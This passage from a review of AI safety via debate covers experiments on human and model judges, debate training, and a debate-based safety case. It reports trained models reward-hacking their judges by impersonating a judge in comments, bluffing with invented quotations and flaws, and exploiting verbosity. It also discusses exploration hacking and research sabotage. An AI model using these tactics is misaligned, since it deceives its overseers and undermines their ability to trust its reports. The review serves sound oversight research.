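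Belief bias also persisted after the debates. Among judges who held the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most still gave the wrong answer. High confidence helped only moderately in identifying correct verdicts. In a larger pool that included judges from a later experiment on group discussion, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 94% at the same threshold, but they had verified quotations.

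The researchers also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure (49% to 67%) includes the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who answered the same question twice reached a similar final accuracy of 57.6%, though the true difference between the groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

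### Controversial claims

People knew little about those topics and were not very sure of their first answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead studied COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who assessed factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions.

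Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate beat consultancy by about 15 points among people with mainstream views and by about five among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not statistically significant. Mainstream views did not guarantee a right answer, since both groups started at a little over 60%. Someone who believes masks work might, for example, reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

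The switching rates in the table follow from the published figures of the two studies.

| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges who switched | Right judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, unfamiliar science | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| People, unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |
| Mainstream views, COVID-19 | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
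| Mainstream views, COVID-19 | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42% | 36% |

A consultant corrected about as many wrong judges as a pair of debaters did. But judges who were already right were much more likely to abandon their answer when a consultant argued against it and nobody was there to defend it. The sceptics did not clearly show this pattern, and switched in similar ways under both methods.

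Even without an opponent, consultants were more persuasive when they were right. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, it persuaded 75% of the judges if it was right and 51% if it was wrong. These judges' accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, because 140 of them had started with the right answer and only 83 with the wrong one.

Consultancy also left people more overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Part of debate's lead may be because consultancy is a weak baseline, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a setting that can induce automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's advice.

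### Model judges

Carro and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiment with language models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change just short of significance (p = 0.068). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest judges, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

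The models probably knew many of the answers from their training, and this alone makes improvement difficult. Claude Sonnet 4 switched its answer on 18% of the questions it had wrong and 10% of those it had right, so the correct side was more persuasive. But at a starting accuracy of 85%, the switch rate on wrong answers would have to be nearly six times the rate on right answers for accuracy to rise. Consultancy also lowered the model's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

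To get judges that were wrong about half the time before the debate, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, but neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

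It is hard to say how much of this is belief bias. The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong reasons, and models may differ in which instruction they follow. Several of the 2026 judges were also not much weaker than the debater, so the experiment provides little evidence about much weaker judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, it was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% without a profile.

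### When style beats substance

Some experiments give the false side a better style and measure how often it wins. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. One copy of a small open model explained the correct answer in neutral terms, a second argued forcefully for a false one, and a third chose between them. Agarwal and Khanna weighted each mistake by the judge's confidence, cᵢ:

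(sum of cᵢ over wrong verdicts) / (sum of cᵢ over all verdicts)

If a judge is wrong twice with confidence 0.9 and right eight times with confidence 0.6, the plain error rate is 20%, but the rate weighted by confidence is 27%. All five models tested sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. For most of them, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were 90–120 words long, and it was higher on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky. Because neither side could reply to the other and only the false side was trying to persuade, the experiment is evidence about how gullible judges are rather than about debate.

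In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how style affected the verdicts of 369 human judges in a full debate. Two models debated a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's turns to include needless jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to information from the opening. These changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone.

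The effect could be smaller in a debate with a live opponent. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side and left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the padding. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none in the opposite direction. Pointing out the trick might well help, since the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

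Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so speaking order may not explain this large gap. The two stories in which the honest side spoke second may have been harder than the other two.

An honest debater can also argue well and still lose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 debates about logic puzzles in which its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ruled for the wrong side. Eleven of the errors came from the judge's faulty logic, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In six of another 12 failures, on TruthfulQA, the dishonest debater won by exploiting an ambiguous question.

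### Arguing against one's own belief

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie may depend on what the debater believes as well as on what is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), using 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion that have no agreed answer. They counted a position as a model's belief if the model kept it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

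All four won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the original claim about lying. But on a given question, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of the debates, whoever was arguing for it. If the judge and the debaters shared many opinions, those opinions would win more often even if the models argued just as well for the other side. In a separate comparison of single arguments, GPT-5 rated the ones that went against a model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

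When the models could choose a side and learned that the judge was likely to disagree with them, they often gave up their own position and argued for the judge's. Letting debaters choose their answer during training is supposed to lead them towards the truth, but it could equally lead them towards whatever the judge already thinks.

### Juries

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), name biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is about how debaters could exploit such biases. Judge hacking is reward hacking directed at the judge. Carro and colleagues (2026) summarise the paper as arguing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

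If one judge trusts any paper with a large sample, adding two more judges with the same habit doesn't help. If the three judges have different weaknesses, the debater has to find a claim that fools at least two of them.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. To test human voting, they sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028), but most of the improvement came from the debates. Individuals in the largely overlapping pool of judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added only about one to four points.

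Talking in small groups after the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of model juries. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy under weighted voting rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, and seven copies did no better than three. In half of these panels, the researchers had instructed a majority to hold the false belief, so a vote could succeed only if the debate had changed some members' views. Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

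During the discussions, judges conformed, meaning they switched to their peers' answer because their peers held it. In uniform panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The lone correct judges gave way more often even though they were slightly more confident on average. Either the false arguments were more persuasive or the models held on to the false belief more firmly once instructed to adopt it.

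Panels that mixed five models and a range of demographic profiles showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, wrong minorities switched 27.8% of the time and correct ones 11.1%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the models from those of the profiles. For three-judge panels, the difference between mixed and uniform panels could have been due to chance.

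Combining different models may not be enough to improve accuracy much. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Debate among the judges never beat the strongest member alone.

Carro and colleagues did not test voting by panels of different models, which would have been closest to the proposed remedy. Their debaters also argued for statements fixed in advance, so they could not search for the claims that a particular panel was worst at judging.

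## Training models to win debates

In debate training by self-play, one model plays both proposer and critic and learns from the votes of a weaker judge, which is not trained. In both roles, the model first reasons where neither its opponent nor the judge can see. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. The training algorithm then makes the outputs with higher rewards in each role more likely.

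Training a model to win debates requires comparing alternatives. The software used by Kenton and colleagues picks one turn of the debate at random, has the model write several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. If three critiques of the same solution score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, training makes the model more likely to write critiques like the one that scored 0.75.

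Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's answers become more accurate, because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer.

### Three measures of success

Training can improve the accuracy of the proposer's answers, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts or the honesty of the critiques while making the other two worse. For example, a critic that exaggerates might lead the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. If the proposer gets a reward of 1 for each accepted solution, it still averages 0.20 for a correct solution and 0.05 for a wrong one, so it gains by being right.

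Kenton and colleagues measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct approvals and correct rejections, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.63. Later in training, the proposer is no more accurate but has become more persuasive, and the judge approves 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93, while the judge's MCC falls to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

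### Early training on hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters based on its model Claude 2, using questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing its opponent's. Anthropic also trained the judge, using the correct answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. Another judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the gain came from the first judge getting better at reading arguments. But Anthropic found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

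A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported such a link. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win two-turn debates before a judge model that they had tuned on earlier human verdicts and then frozen. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

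Refutation seemed to contribute little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading opposing arguments by two consultants that had never seen each other's work. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates.

Neither experiment could show whether debate training improves a model's own answers, because the researchers decided which answer each debater would defend.

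### Mathematics with a frozen judge

In the August 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer chose its own answer. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash debated, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems not used in training by itself. The debating model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

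Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other sources of reward. In one, the same judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, which gives an approximate upper limit on how well training on a judge's reward could work. The table shows the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
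|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is less certain than it looks because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate peaks higher than the other judge-based method, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

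They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, since a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. With debate, the reward rose more slowly and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so a developer could stop late without losing much accuracy.

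Slower learning may explain part of this difference, because a model that learns more slowly may also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. The three runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how soon hacking would begin at the lower rate.

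Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018. They matched proposers from each stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The proposer kept improving for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycles afterwards.

### What the proposer and the critic learned

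Without a critic, the proposer learned to put comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

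These tricks may spread easily to new problems. A model's rewards from the judge carried over to problems outside its training data better than its rewards for correct answers did, and the gap widened when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data. Their explanation is that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn a trick from a few problems and use it everywhere.

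When there was a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not impersonate anyone. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as critics told to present the strongest case against every solution, because both were rewarded only for rejections.

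Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge took length as a sign of strength. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. When the critic wins every debate, right and wrong solutions both get no reward, so the proposer can't learn to prefer the right ones.

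They also think speaking second favours the critic, which can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. In their view, a critic will hack the judge unless the rules restrict it. The word limit prevents this, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

To test how much the results depend on the judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The weaker judge's MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critique. With the reply, which had not helped the stronger judge, the weaker judge's final accuracy nearly matched what the stronger one had achieved with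 a critique alone.

The transcripts are less encouraging. With the weaker judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The proposer learned to answer in the same style and accuse the critic in return, but its replies still seem to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. A program like the one Khan and colleagues used to verify quotations from stories could catch an invented quotation, but not a false claim about what an accurate quotation implies.

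In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. Training gradually overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked about as high as with a normally instructed proposer. This happened with and without a critic, but accuracy again peaked higher in debate, where the critic was present, and the judge stayed more accurate.

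They also instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors until training ended, and the judge believed many of them. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as before.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The model had little reason to keep following the instruction, because ignoring it and solving the problem was an easier way to earn the reward. A model that had acquired a harmful aim in earlier training might behave differently, but they leave that case to future work.

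### Better answers despite worse verdicts

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate as training went on, but the critic also exploited the judge more. The debaters were a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, both versions of debate produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training with true answers.

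The critic won by harshly condemning nearly every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The proposer kept improving anyway, presumably because correct solutions still did somewhat better than wrong ones. These results come from one random seed, so they are only early evidence.

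Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, which came from an easier collection. They believe this led the other team to handicap the model artificially by limiting how long it could reason. The task Kenton and colleagues used left more room to improve at both solving and criticising. But the critic had the same incentives in both experiments. It spoke last in a two-turn debate and never gained by admitting that a solution was right, so it bluffed whenever the judge let it.

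If a developer only wants a better proposer, some bluffing by the critic may be tolerable. Bluffing matters more if the developer plans to use the critic at run time or show its objections to a person.

### Whether an untrained critic is enough

A critic that is never trained can't learn to hack the judge. It also takes less compute, and in some tests it does just as well as a trained one. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without training any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles, then 50 critiques of each solution. For each pair of solution and critique, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was right.

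With these 2,500 scores, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of n solutions and the critic the best of m critiques. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that the one in place k is the best of n random draws is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

For n = 10 and N = 50, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic's choice is calculated first, so each solution's score already reflects the attack it would face. Raising n or m imitates stronger training of the proposer or the critic, respectively.

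Selecting solutions for the judge's approval, without any critique, made them less accurate on the programming questions. Adding a single critique, not selected from several, reversed this effect and also raised accuracy on the formal proofs. Using the best of ten critiques made no clear further difference on programming, proofs or puzzles. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

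This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who report that frozen critics did no better than no critic and conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. They mention this result in a single sentence about preliminary experiments and give no figures. Their frozen critics were existing models called through an interface. Arcadia Alignment describes its own evidence on training the critic as inconclusive. Selecting a few critiques from a limited pool makes the estimates noisy, so a small benefit would be hard to detect.

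Both findings could be right, because the two methods test the critic in different ways. Best-of-n selection picks the solution that happens to score best on one question, then starts afresh on the next. Reinforcement learning updates the model across questions, so over thousands of debates the proposer can learn what a particular critic always misses. The frozen critic and judge together then act as a fixed source of reward with its own weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues suspect that, with strong enough training, a model will find flaws in any such source, however intelligent it is.

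A frozen critic may also be useful only for a while. One of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions for a useful critic is that it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A frozen critic could meet this condition at first, then lose its advantage as the proposer's errors become subtler.

The critics in the best-of-n study were also unusually weak. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so a critic often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before it reached a real one. By then the judge was discounting what the critic said. The judge also had to give its estimate without reasoning first. Arcadia Alignment says its questions may also have been too easy, since in some cases an untrained critic had already brought the proposer close to its best possible accuracy.

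*RLAC* (2025) provides evidence for training critics, but in a game where bluffing earns no reward. The critic names one likely fault, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an outside checker tests it. The critic earns 1 if the fault is real and 0 otherwise, and the proposer earns the opposite. Trained critics worked better than fixed ones. When an eight-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct with RLAC, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact, and RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks.

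Training apparently makes a critic better at both finding and inventing faults, and *RLAC*'s checker rewards only the real ones. When a fallible judge gives the reward instead, the balance between finding and inventing depends on how easily the judge accepts an invented fault. The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to rerun the mathematics experiment with a frozen critic, at the same learning rate, and see whether accuracy falls late in training.

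### What makes a judge easy to hack

Kenton and colleagues wrote that reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether reward hacking depends on the gap in ability between the two or only on the judge's quality. Wang trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The setup had no critic, and the judges came from several model families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

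In a typical error that fooled a judge, the larger model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with seven billion parameters accepted the solution.

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculated how much of each judge's remaining resistance had disappeared:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is that share before training. One judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, so h was about 0.37.

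In the main comparison, h reached one half sooner for the judge with the larger size advantage over its model. This took roughly 26 training steps for a three-billion-parameter judge with about six times as many parameters as its model, and roughly 90 steps for a seven-billion-parameter judge with about five times as many. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training was a better predictor than size advantage of how badly it was eventually fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings.

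However, Wang could not statistically separate the two explanations with only 12 pairings. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve about as many problems as that model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the much weaker supervisors that debate is meant to help. Its results do fit Kenton and colleagues' claim that a worse judge is easier to hack. A judge's size is only a rough guide to its quality, since h ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for judges of seven or eight billion parameters from three families.

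Judges can also share weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen model on its own verdicts, in a format that kept it from reasoning at length. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of them were correct. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three judges had to agree.

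Changing the judge's procedure worked far better than the panel. The judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the given one, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. Training with the stricter procedure as the reward prevented the hacking altogether.

This remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou shows that a judge who truly works independently accepts wrong answers no more often than it makes its own errors, which was about 7% of the time on these easy problems. On a problem beyond its ability, such a judge would also reject correct answers. Scalable oversight mostly concerns problems like these, where the judge needs the critic's help.

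### Rewarding the critic for accurate criticism

A critic may correctly identify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, against a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. When it was instead rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or its initial judgments too hard to change. Under that reward, it may be easier for a critic to bluff than to explain why a solution is wrong.

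Developers can instead reward criticism for being true. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. They trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If mathematicians had scored the proof s and the verifier scored it s′, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

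This meant that if the mathematicians had given a proof 0, the verifier could also give it 0, invent a flaw to justify the score, and still receive the full reward.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by training a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. The meta-verifier checked whether each reported flaw existed and whether the flaws justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw received little or no reward. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier also gave these ratings, part of the rise could reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no more accurate.

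The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on how accurately and honestly it did so. It therefore got more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the most for fixing the flaw before submitting the proof.

Mathematicians provided independent evidence by grading the final proofs. Using a large search that generated, checked and revised many proofs of each problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues did not compare this method with debate training, so the scores can't show which is better.

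Unlike a debate critic, the verifier isn't rewarded when a proof fails, so it has no incentive to attack a sound one. But training it to report honestly requires people who can grade proofs and reports, at least at first. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced those people with an automated procedure. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports that gave a proof a low score, the proof received that score, and if it confirmed no flaws, the proof received full marks.

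In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgment. The procedure works because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, and repeated attempts find more flaws. But if the verifier missed a mistake in every attempt, the flawed proof would receive full marks, and the next verifier would learn from that label to miss the same mistake.

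## What a safety case based on debate requires

A developer deciding whether to use a model trained by debate can use a safety case, which is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

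The system in the sketch is a future agent, somewhat better than people at AI research, that works inside the company that built it. It might sabotage that research, for example by faking data or leaving bugs in experiments. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The safety argument consists of four claims, all of which must hold.

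| Claim | Support that Buhl and colleagues propose | What was missing in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that good, affordable strategies exist; rewards that have stopped rising | Evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| A model that plays this well seldom gives wrong answers | A proof about the debate protocol; tests of human judges | A published proof; evidence that arguments are stable and human judgments good enough |
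| The error rate stays low in use | Debates and training that continue during use | A demonstration on a real system |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the agent can do; an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage takes | Numbers for a real system |

### Training that explores enough

When a model's rewards stop rising, it may have found the best strategy, or it may be stuck where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. It may also be exploration hacking, which means deliberately not trying some behaviour so that training can't reinforce it. This could work because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. For example, a model reviewing code might know an objection that would expose a hidden flaw but never raise it, and the developer would see the rewards level off as usual.

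Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. They don't know how to get one, but they list several ideas. A developer could freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If Bob can't reduce her reward by much, she probably wasn't exploration hacking. A developer could also have a trusted model write many versions of each argument and measure how much reward the best one earns. However, a trusted model may be unable to think of the arguments that a stronger model is withholding.

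Buhl and colleagues prefer this approach to looking for hidden motives because a developer can measure reward but can't easily define scheming. The approach is useful only if the reward is right, since a model that explores more under a bad judge will find more ways to exploit the judge. They admit that they have only a hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately trained to withhold a skill can resist reinforcement learning meant to bring it out, and they warn that this could undermine safety cases based on debate.

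The claim about training has gained some support since 2025. In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, accuracy levelled off without cycling, but the game was much simpler than prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues had in mind when they wrote the sketch. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models on that protocol, which was unsuccessful. The experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters and questions from QuALITY, with a stronger model in place of the human. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely related to one another, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50% even though it had the story.

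Guan and Hou conclude that incentives can work in theory without producing strategies that training can find. They consider the problem structural, but list small models and short debates among the study's limitations. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about where successful training would lead.

### A game that rewards correct answers

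Even perfect play is useful only if it leads to correct answers, and the developer can't check most answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with a hypothetical process that is far too large to run. It would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge the end of each line of argument. Irving asks separately whether this full process would be safe even with small errors and whether debate training reproduces its results.

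Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the match between debate and the full process, because the debaters might never find a hidden flaw that the full process would reach. Later work has strengthened this part of the case more than any other. Prover-estimator debate was unpublished when the sketch appeared, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published and corrected its proof. Li and colleagues added a simpler protocol in October 2026.

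However, both protocols need stable arguments, and the proofs don't show that research questions usually have them. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank. They note that a lack of stability would make the system less useful rather than unsafe, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is unstable. Irving, now at the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. He also said that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely work at scale, and that debates between current models break down after a few turns.

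The full process could also be wrong. Debate might never establish some true claims, because an experienced researcher may sense which project will succeed without being able to justify it step by step. It might also approve false claims, for example if a debater changed the meaning of a word from one branch to the next. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

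Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest requirements to meet. Random human mistakes should average out over training, but consistent ones will not. A developer could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, though people may have different weaknesses on research questions that nobody can check. Since people can't judge every debate, a model would also have to predict their judgments accurately and without colluding with the debaters. Juries have so far added too little accuracy to solve this problem.

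### Errors that people share

Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The remedy assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction, ε, of questions drawn from some distribution, but nobody has to know which ones.

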